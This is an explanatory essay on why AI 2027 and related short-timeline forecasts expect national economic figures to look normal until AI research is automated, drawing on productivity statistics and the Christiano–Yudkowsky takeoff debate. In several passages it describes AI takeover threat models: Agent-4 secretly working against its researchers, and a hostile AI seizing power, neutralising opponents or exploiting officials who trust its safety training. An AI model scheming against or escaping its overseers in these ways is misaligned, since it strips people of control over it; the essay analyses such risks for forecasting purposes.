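# Why short-timeline AI scenarios expect little economic change before AI research is automated

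## What is being claimed about AI and the economy?

Some forecasters think that AI able to transform the world may well arrive within a few years of the mid-2020s. Several of them also expect national growth and productivity figures to look ordinary until late in the process, because they think AI will take over AI research before most other work. The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose systems go from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superhuman researchers in late 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the group behind it, the AI Futures Project.

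The claim matters because it answers an objection to short timelines. If a doubter points out that economic growth has barely changed, the forecaster can reply that little change should be expected before AI research is automated.

AI "timelines" are estimates of when some very capable kind of AI will arrive, and short timelines put that date only a few years away. The usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters' dates differ partly because definitions of AGI vary. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI, and *AI 2027* defines it as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

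Automation of AI research means that AI systems do the coding, run the experiments and eventually choose what to study next. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task a lab's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. An AI with the same mastery of all research tasks follows in August, and superintelligence in December. Forecasters call the period from automated research to abilities far beyond human ones the "takeoff". The group's later work starts from a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

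*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up research with a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress that a lab makes in one week with AI help. A multiplier of 1.5 means a week and a half of progress every week, after accounting for time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power. So when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its overall progress is only about five times faster. A high multiplier also may not last. In *AI 2027*'s example, a 100-fold multiplier would halve the cost of training a given model every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress plateaued.

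None of these milestones is an economic quantity. A lab could pass the first of them without selling anything new.

### What the national figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period, and real GDP removes the effect of rising prices. US real GDP grew by 2.5% in 2022, 2.9% in 2023, 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) series. Growth of 2% to 3% a year has therefore been roughly normal in recent years.

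GDP can grow simply because people work more hours. Labour productivity removes that effect by dividing output by hours worked. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that labour productivity in nonfarm business, which accounts for about three quarters of GDP, has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947.

Output per hour can rise in turn because workers have more equipment, or because the workforce has become more skilled. Total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains after statisticians allow for both. They divide an index of output by an index of capital and labour combined. The two productivity measures fit together approximately like this:

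labour productivity growth ≈ contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workforce skills + TFP growth

For 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) release gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points for the three parts, against labour productivity growth of 2.2% (the gap is due to rounding). TFP has grown by an average of 0.9% a year since 1987. It is a residual that includes the effects of new technology, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, so a rise in TFP would not by itself show that AI caused it.

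The choice of measure matters when spending on AI is heavy, because a construction boom could raise GDP without raising TFP. Building a data centre adds immediately to GDP, minus the value of any imports, and to the capital stock. It raises TFP only if the economy then gets more output from the same quantity of capital and labour.

All three vary a good deal without any help from AI. These are average annual growth rates, in percent, for private nonfarm business, from the same release:

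| Measure | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Labour productivity growth in the best of these periods was more than a percentage point above the worst. Growth varies far more between single quarters. The annualised rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Estimates also change after publication. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the Bureau raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. An AI contribution of, say, 0.3 percentage points a year could be real and worth a great deal of money, yet still be hard to find in data like these. Here, a macroeconomic signal means a change large enough to stand out from this ordinary variation.

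When people call the economic effects in short-timeline scenarios "muted", they mean that no such signal appears in national totals, not that nothing economic happens. In *AI 2027*, AI companies' revenue and spending on computing grow enormously and the stock market booms, all before the superhuman coder arrives.

### The claim in three steps

Put as plainly as possible, the claim is this:

1. AI automates AI research before it automates most other work.
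2. While that is happening, the labs use their strongest systems mainly inside their own walls.
3. The wider economy changes only afterwards, once far more capable systems go on sale and other organisations put them to work.

*AI 2027* contains all three. OpenBrain aims its models at AI research because automating more of its own research helps it move faster in its race against American rivals and China. Its multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 when the superhuman coder arrives in March, 10 by June and about 50 by September.

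OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, the January 2027 model, partly because it looks dangerous and partly because the company wants to concentrate on its own research. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know what the model can do. OpenBrain also keeps its successor, Agent-3, in-house. In May the President's advisers wonder about an economic crisis, and the story describes the lack of a release as "giving some breathing room before any job loss". The secrecy covers only the strongest systems. The company sells weaker models throughout, and by late 2026 some people have already lost their jobs to them.

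OpenBrain doesn't sell anything close to its best model until July 2027, when it releases a cheaper and somewhat weaker version of Agent-3, four months after the superhuman coder arrives. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029, a year or so after superintelligence, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. The most important events would therefore be over before GDP figures changed much.

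Someone could accept only part of this argument. AI might well automate research first, even if labs sell each new system as soon as it works because they need the revenue to pay for their computers. Other industries would then get the same tools at almost the same time, and how long the economy went with little change would depend on how slowly they adopted them. Economists call that delay the diffusion lag. It would limit AI's effect on economic figures under almost any view of AI, including the view that AGI is fifty years away.

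### A scenario and a forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, meaning one detailed story about how events might go. Its authors also made a probability forecast, which estimates how likely each of many possible outcomes is. Treating the scenario as the forecast has caused a good deal of confusion.

Lifland explained on AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote a story because they knew of no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. They wrote it one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and then gave it two endings. Each added detail makes the story more concrete but less likely to come true exactly as told. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%.

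The year in the title causes more confusion because it was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was even, were later. In a forecast with a long tail, the mode and the median can differ by years. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over the decades after that. These numbers are invented, but the shape is typical. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the same person thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

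When the scenario came out in April 2025, the actual medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Both have changed since. Alexander said they kept 2027 because it had been Kokotajlo's median when the project began, it was still his most likely year, and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that he expected slower progress in four cases out of five.

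The authors treat the pace of the story differently from its start date. They describe the progress during 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything, as close to their median guess, though they think it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. They are more confident about 2025 and 2026 than about later years, because their forecasts for those two years mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI's contribution to AI research becomes the main driver of progress, which they regard as much harder to predict.

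The scenario describes an order of events, but readers can't infer from it how likely productivity growth is to exceed, say, 4% in 2027. That order could be right even if every date is several years too early, and AGI arriving on schedule wouldn't show that the order was right.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the forecasters are right that AI research will be automated before AI changes the economy much. If a year of normal growth is then about as probable when AGI is three years away as when it is thirty years away, observing one is little help in choosing between the two timelines. Small measured effects would then be non-diagnostic. The standard test is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. When the ratio is close to 1, the observation shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

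A separate question is whether the forecasters have made their prediction unfalsifiable, meaning that they could explain away any result.

A belief can be open to refutation even when the evidence available now doesn't test it. Suppose a woman plants tulip bulbs in October, and her neighbour says that squirrels have eaten them. Bare soil in December doesn't show who is right, because bulbs have no leaves then whether or not they are alive. If she thought the odds were even in October, she should still think so. But living bulbs would almost certainly come up by April. If she gives bare soil in April a 5% chance with healthy bulbs and a 100% chance with eaten ones, seeing it should cut her confidence that the bulbs are alive from 50% to just under 5%. She could also find out sooner by digging one up.

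Labour productivity in American nonfarm business rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If the three-step claim is right, someone who expects AGI before 2030 and someone who expects none this century could both have predicted that figure. The forecast can be tested at the date by which the forecaster said the automated coder would exist. Testing it sooner would mean looking inside the labs to see whether AI is speeding up research, and by how much.

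The gardener would go wrong only if she saw bare soil in April, said the plants must be a late variety, and said the same thing the following spring. Even then, her reasoning about December would have been correct.

Someone who grows tulips knows from other years how long they stay underground. AI forecasters have no such record, because nobody has yet watched AI automate its own research from start to finish. They have to estimate how long the quiet period of little economic change will last from their theory, and the quiet period doesn't test that theory.

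## What does AI 2027 say will happen to the economy, and when?

*AI 2027* gives no figure for GDP, productivity or economic growth at any date before AI takes over AI research. It first mentions GDP in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder appears, without giving a number. Readers mostly have to infer from what *AI 2027* leaves out that the economy changes little. The scenario does contain a good deal about jobs, share prices, company revenue and spending on computers, some of it in footnotes.

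### Up to the end of 2026

In AI 2027, companies start advertising AI agents to the public as personal assistants in mid-2025 but struggle to find regular users. The agents are unreliable and the better ones cost hundreds of dollars a month, though many companies find ways to fit them into their work. AI 2027 says in a footnote that AI companies' revenue still triples over 2025, OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion, and annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion.

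OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026. The scenario compares the model to a "scatterbrained employee" who does well under careful management. People who know how to use it automate the routine parts of their jobs.

In AI 2027, job losses begin in late 2026, after OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much and is easier to adapt to particular uses. AI takes some jobs and creates others, but the scenario gives no total for either. It names only one affected occupation, junior software engineering, where the job market is in turmoil because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. People who can manage and check teams of AIs do very well. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington. Share prices rise 30% over the year, led by OpenBrain, the chipmaker Nvidia and the companies that have made the best use of AI assistants.

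The Department of Defense is one clear case of the diffusion lag. It gives OpenBrain more and more contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but is slow to use the systems because of bureaucracy and procurement rules.

The website also shows a panel of figures for late 2026:

| Measure | OpenBrain | All AI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $35 billion | no figure |
| Annual cost of computing | $40 billion | no figure |
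| Cost of the computing equipment in use | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Peak power | 6 GW | 38 GW, of which 33 GW in the US |

The $1 trillion appears to be the total cost of all the computing equipment in use, including what companies bought in earlier years. The panel's heading, "global AI capex" (capital expenditure), sounds like a year's spending, but in the small print the figure is the cost of owning the computing power then active. The 33 gigawatts in the United States are 2.5% of the country's generating capacity. OpenBrain's computing costs alone are higher than its revenue, so it still depends on investors.

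### January to October 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January partly because the model is dangerous and the company is focused on research. A footnote adds that Agent-2 is still improving quickly with further training, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product yet, and that AI companies often take a few months to release a finished model anyway. There would therefore be some delay before release even if OpenBrain had no interest in secrecy.

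AI development also creates work at this stage. OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks so that Agent-2 can learn from the recordings. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that this employs about 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year.

When the superhuman coder arrives in March, OpenBrain runs enough copies to equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That is equivalent to the labour of 1.5 million excellent programmers, nearly as many as there are software developers in the United States. OpenBrain sells none of this labour. It also keeps its own engineers, because it needs them to manage the AIs and because good judgement about what to research has proved hard to train. The gap between the AI that exists and the AI that anyone can buy is the "breathing room" that the President's advisers see in May. By June, most people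 at OpenBrain can no longer contribute anything useful.

In July, rival American companies release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, but consultants who help businesses adopt AI do better than ever. Investors pour billions into start-ups that build products on top of other companies' AI, and developers make polished video games in a month. Nearly every white-collar profession has several credible start-ups promising to "disrupt" it.

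By August the stock market is in a historic boom. When people complain about AI, the White House points to the boom and offers job training and unemployment insurance.

AI 2027 gives its most specific forecast about work in a footnote to its October 2027 section. By then, AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by 1% (presumably one percentage point) over the previous twelve months but is still well within its historic range. AI has also created some new jobs, and economists disagree about its effects.

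This footnote is the closest the scenario comes to forecasting muted effects, but it doesn't fit easily with normal productivity growth. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of American jobs in 2024 were remote. AI would then be doing 5% of all the jobs that existed in 2024. If unemployment had risen by only one percentage point, most of the people who used to do those jobs must have found other work or stopped looking for it.

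The effect on output depends on what happens to the workers AI replaces. If four-fifths of them found new jobs and were as productive as before, the country would have their new work as well as the AI's, and output would be about 4% higher than otherwise, minus the cost of running the AI. That is more than a normal year's growth, and a good part of it would probably arrive within a few months of July, when a strong and cheap model first goes on sale. If most of the workers moved into much less productive jobs or left the labour force, the gain could be small. The footnote is consistent with either outcome, so a reader could accept it and still expect a visible jump in productivity by the end of 2027.

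### After October 2027

In October, researchers find signs that Agent-4, the successor to Agent-3, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings. In one the race continues, and in the other OpenBrain slows down and goes back to safer systems.

| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
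| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| First remark about GDP | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Public release of superhuman AI | by mid-2028 | May 2028 |
| A million new robots a month | end of 2028 | projected for mid-2028 |

In the race ending, *AI 2027* describes GDP as "ballooning" during the 2027 holiday season. At that point only senior politicians, officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5, the newest system. Other people in government, the media, the armed forces and business get software and smaller AIs designed by Agent-5, and the result is like the dot-com boom squeezed into a month. Growth is "stratospheric" by mid-2028, after OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to everyone. Many people lose their jobs, but they don't mind because AI systems advising the government manage the change so well.

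The interval is longer and less happy in the slowdown ending. Congress sends payments to displaced workers in late 2027, like those it made during the COVID-19 pandemic. Job losses are accelerating by February 2028, when OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, and in May both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. *AI 2027* doesn't mention GDP in this ending, again with the word "stratospheric", until October 2028, nineteen months after the superhuman coder.

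In one ending, workers suffer for most of a year before anyone mentions fast growth. Someone who had just lost a job in 2028 would not call the economic change muted, even if GDP looked normal that quarter.

Both endings come with one estimate of how fast the economy eventually grows: about 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than now, reached over a few years. The starting point is an economy that doubles roughly every twenty years, which is growth of about 3.5% a year. Since 10 to the power of 1.5 is about 32, the new doubling time would be:

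20 years ÷ 32 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months

An economy growing at that rate would triple every year.

Most of this growth comes from robots building factories that build more robots. AI 2027 compares this to the conversion of car factories to aircraft and tank production in the Second World War, but has it happen about five times faster because superintelligences direct every step. It acknowledges that all of this is uncertain, and likens estimating the pace to asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars.

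In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why the factories come so late in the scenario. Sceptics expect two sets of obstacles. The first, which includes a shortage of computing power, slows the improvement of AI. The second, which includes regulations and the time it takes to build factories, slows AI's effect on the economy. If both sets hold, AI and the economy change together over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the first set, so in its scenario AI becomes superintelligent while most factories are still much as they were. Superintelligence then overcomes much of the second set.

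### How large are the effects before July 2027?

OpenBrain's $35 billion of revenue in 2026 would be a little over 0.1% of American GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, one of the background papers, projects that the leading company's revenue will roughly triple each year. That would bring it to about $105 billion in 2027, still only about 0.35% of GDP.

Customers can gain more from AI than they pay for it. A company might pay $200 a month for an agent that saves it $2,000. But for AI to raise national output by 1% in 2026, users would have to gain about $300 billion, nearly nine times what they pay OpenBrain. Counting payments to other AI companies would lower that multiple, but it would still have to be high, even though the scenario's agents need careful management and one of their biggest customers is struggling with its own procurement rules. I read AI 2027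 as implying that AI has only a small effect on productivity until mid-2027, though it never gives a figure.

Somewhat faster GDP growth in 2025 or 2026 would be consistent with *AI 2027*, provided it came from building data centres and related spending. If annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion in 2025, the increase equals about 0.7% of American GDP. The true addition to GDP would be smaller, because some of the data centres are abroad and much of the money buys imported chips, but it could be enough to notice in a year when growth would otherwise have been 2%. Rising share prices would probably lead shareholders to spend more as well. Much faster productivity growth across ordinary businesses in the same years would be a surprise in the scenario.

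AI 2027 is most definite about the AI industry's boom, a bad job market for new programmers from late 2026, and explosive economic growth in 2028. It does not specify the economy's growth rate for 2026 and 2027, inflation, or interest rates.

### Other people with short timelines

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a predecessor to *AI 2027* on his own, called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It deals mostly with chatbots, propaganda and computer chips. Introducing *AI 2027* for the AI Futures Project, he said he had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, before the period that matters most here. *AI 2027* claims successes for the earlier scenario, such as predicting the rise of step-by-step reasoning in AI models, export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million. None of these is a forecast of output or employment, so they are weak evidence of how well he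 predicts the economy.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, also thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and expected automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence. His commercial forecasts were more aggressive than *AI 2027*'s, with AI revenue reaching an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026.

Aschenbrenner had a different reason for thinking that the broad economic effects might come suddenly. Companies have to do a lot of tedious work to fit a half-capable AI into their business. He thought that before they finished, better systems might arrive in the form of a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company much as a new employee does. Many businesses would then go from using little AI to using a great deal. By this argument, even if OpenBrain had sold Agent-2 as soon as it was ready, the economy might still have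 looked fairly normal until Agent-3-mini.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is harder to compare because it is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Even with that delay, the plan would involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year", according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview Kokotajlo gave in July 2026. This presumably means that output roughly doubles each year. Only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

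In *Plan A*, the economy is unrecognisable at least five years before superintelligence, whereas in *AI 2027*'s race ending nearly all of the change comes after it. Kokotajlo's team wrote both, so they evidently believe that AI well short of superintelligence could transform an economy if it had several years to do so. In *AI 2027*, only nine months pass between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, and the lack of earlier economic change depends heavily on that speed. If progress after the superhuman coder were five times slower, which the team considers plausible, those nine months would become almost four years, and it's much harder to believe that the national figures would show no change in that time.

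Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has short timelines but also warns of early and obvious economic disruption. In a statement that Kokotajlo and Lifland quote, he expects AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job.

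*AI 2027* has unemployment rising by about one percentage point by October 2027. The two forecasts could both be right, because Amodei's five years run to 2030 and the scenario's mass job losses fall in 2028, but they differ on what has to happen first. In *AI 2027*, most office workers keep their jobs for as long as OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. Amodei was warning about ordinary employers adopting the models that AI companies sell, and those employers could stop hiring graduates well before any lab had automated its own research.

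## Where did the idea that growth arrives late come from?

The idea is older than *AI 2027* and came out of a dispute about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky expected a far more abrupt one. Ten years later, economic growth became a common way to tell the two views apart.

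### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means average growth of 19% a year, which is slow only compared with doubling in one.

He reasoned that people can usually build a worse version of something before a good one. An AI somewhat worse than a world-transforming AI would still affect growth and military power nearly as much, so AI capable of producing 50% annual growth should arrive before AI capable of producing 100%. He thought the gap would probably be years, rather than months or decades. A reader quoted his argument while discussing Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI*.

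Even a takeoff that passes this test could look sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a simple model in which AI can replace people at any task and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the numbers look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
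| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would take it past double, so this takeoff counts as slow. But in year 0, AI adds less than one percentage point to growth, which normal variation could easily hide. Someone who accepts Christiano's test can therefore expect ordinary growth figures until about four years before the economy starts doubling annually. If AI output more than tripled each year instead, the takeoff would count as fast.

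*AI 2027*'s *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's revenue will triple each year. Starting from $35 billion in 2026, that revenue would take about six years to match today's American GDP. This trend is too slow to produce the explosive growth that the scenario puts in 2028, so that growth has to come from AI research speeding up.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether growth comes first

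Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the test in an online chat that MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published in November of that year. Yudkowsky's main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". (World growth was actually 3% to 4%, as Christiano pointed out.)

Yudkowsky thought that regulation and reluctant institutions would keep AI from raising growth much until it was powerful enough to get around them. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait a long time for permission to sell it. Similarly, the company whose AI ended the world might have been able to use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would have ended a few years before regulators approved it.

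He also expected AI's abilities to jump. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain "tech" that humans have, but less than 10% of the impact. Similarly, a small change in a nuclear reactor can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor and improve gradually, making programming much faster well before the end. He imagined trillions of dollars of investment in AI by the late stages, and probably trillions in revenue, compared with the roughly $10 billion he estimated was spent on AI research in 2021. Google was then about 1% of the American economy, and he thought that it and its peers might reach 10% to 20%. He accepted that some places would refuse to build factories, solar panels and robots, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

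Christiano thought AI might double the speed of the whole field of AI research, double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen". *AI 2027* resembles Yudkowsky's forecast in its late economic growth, but its step-by-step automation of research is closer to Christiano's.

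Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet. Christiano suggested that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom", which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic. He said 10% growth was possible under his model, but he would accept that it looked much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. Christiano noticed that Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world ended. They didn't agree on terms that night.

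Christiano's test combines gradual AI progress with growth in output, but Yudkowsky's argument about regulation implies that AI could improve gradually over many years and still have little effect on output. One reader of *Heretical thoughts on AI* made this distinction and thought people should move towards expecting a slow takeoff "without economic consequences". *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short LessWrong post, recommends looking for other measures and asks which ones would have shown computers replacing typists.

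The test also conflicts with short timelines. If AGI arrives in 2030 after a slow takeoff, world output should double from 2025 to 2028 and again in 2029. Kokotajlo observed after the chat that this didn't seem about to happen. He said this mostly made Christiano doubt that AGI would arrive within ten years, while it mostly made Kokotajlo himself doubt that the takeoff would be slow. Christiano gave a slow takeoff a 70% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 30%.

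### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo made his case in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* in December 2020, more than four years before *AI 2027*. He had heard people say that AI able to transform the world must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding at least a little to world growth. Others had told him that anyone who gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025.

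Kokotajlo first argued that faster growth would be a result of AI progress, because he thought nothing except AI was likely to speed up the world economy in the next twenty years or so. Using growth to forecast AI would be like using global temperatures to forecast how much coal and oil people will burn.

What he wanted to forecast was the "point of no return", the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could be the day an AI seizes power, but he thought it would probably be earlier, perhaps when the AI finishes training or even before. This too would be a result of AI progress. Each result requires certain capabilities, and each takes some time to follow once those capabilities exist:

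date of faster growth = date of growth-raising capabilities + time to deploy them

date of no return = date of dangerous capabilities + time for them to take effect

Suppose, with invented dates, that AI able to raise world growth exists by 2030 but takes five years to spread, while dangerous AI arrives in 2032 and takes only a year to put events beyond anyone's control. The point of no return then comes in 2033, two years before growth rises, even though the AI that raises growth was developed first.

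Growth could rise before or after the point of no return, depending on the dates assumed for each. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who claims the two events will come close together must show that they require similar capabilities and have similar delays. He was right, but uncertainty alone can't show which event comes first, and he accepted that growth might rise years before the point of no return. To make the opposite order plausible, he needed to describe specific ways it could happen.

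### How people could lose control first

Some of his routes depend on AI learning dangerous skills early. Winning at politics or war might be easier than speeding up the world economy. It might also be possible sooner, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive AIs. An AI has to cost less than human workers to take over many jobs, but a single AI that cost a million dollars a day could still be the power behind a political faction.

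Other routes depend on growth responding slowly. Companies need time to design products and build factories, and they have to compete with established businesses. Hernán Cortés, by contrast, conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not have to conquer anything, because its only real opponents in 2020 were "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts about it. It could support the officials who already believed its safety training had worked.

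In a cold war between superpowers, governments might also keep most of the best AI research off the market, so growth would stay normal even though the technology to raise it existed. Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's argument about red tape to the LessWrong version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*.

The route closest to *AI 2027* is the one he called an R&D tool "sonic boom", presumably because a supersonic aircraft passes before anyone on the ground hears it. Researchers use AI tools to build better AI tools, then use those to build even better ones. Suppose a tool takes three years to spread widely enough to raise world growth, and researchers produce a much better tool every six months. Even if the labs keep nothing secret, they will be six generations further on by the time the first tool affects the growth figures, and one of the newer tools might be able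 to cause a point of no return very quickly.

According to Kokotajlo's review of the LessWrong version, Christiano's reply was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies will be able to use them to speed up the economy before substantially better ones arrive. In the example above, if a tool spread in six months instead of three years, the labs would be only one generation ahead when growth rose. Kokotajlo found the reply helpful but didn't significantly change his mind. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI spreads compared with how quickly it improves, and neither had a measurement of this.

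Kokotajlo also described a case in which Christiano's test would be falsely reassuring. A government takes over the country's main computing centres and works with a leading technology company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one year, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though people had lost control before any of that growth.

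### Did Europe conquer the world before growth rose?

Kokotajlo used European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700, he wrote, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans. Yet world output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Much of the non-European world had apparently passed the point of no return before growth accelerated.

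A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Europe was already growing unusually fast by 1700. He gave population estimates, taking those for Britain and Spain from the Maddison Project's historical data. They imply these annual growth rates, in percent:

| Period | UK | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

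These figures measure population, but living standards changed so slowly before 1800 that population is also a rough guide to output. Britain's population growth nearly tripled after 1500. Britain also made its largest conquests, in India, after 1750, when its growth had been rising for a long time. Spain is a better example for Kokotajlo, since it conquered much of the Americas while its population growth hardly changed.

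Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output. By his figures, world growth rose from 0.12% in 1650 to 0.40% in 1700, and he said an observer could first have suspected a lasting change around 1700. He still thought that control had passed to Europe by then, but he came to see the precedent as weaker evidence that faster growth comes long after control is lost.

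The reader then shortened the timescale to suit AI. In his version, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and most people recognise only at the end that something fundamental has changed. He wasn't sure that he and Kokotajlo disagreed about this. But those doublings require growth of nearly 5% a year, then more than 10%. Kokotajlo suggested that respectable economists could still call this catch-up growth and noise until about the fifth year of the second doubling, though nobody would describe the figures as normal. European conquest is therefore a better precedent for late recognition of a change in growth than for the flat figures that *AI 2027* implies.

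In a page for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, the research group AI Impacts looked for historical exceptions to Christiano's pattern of a slower doubling before each much faster one. The only likely exception is the start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, though the records are sparse. World output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the previous 1,200 years, but it had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of that growth was probably recovery.

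### Three objections

Kokotajlo rejected the simplest defence of GDP, that it is concrete and easy to measure, because he would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise one of the wrong thing. He proposed judging a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, including whether smaller AI failures give people a warning and whether many different groups have advanced AI. These criteria fit his purpose better than GDP does, but they would make a bet like the one Christiano proposed even harder to settle.

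A stronger objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replied that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then it could probably cause at least one kind of point of no return.

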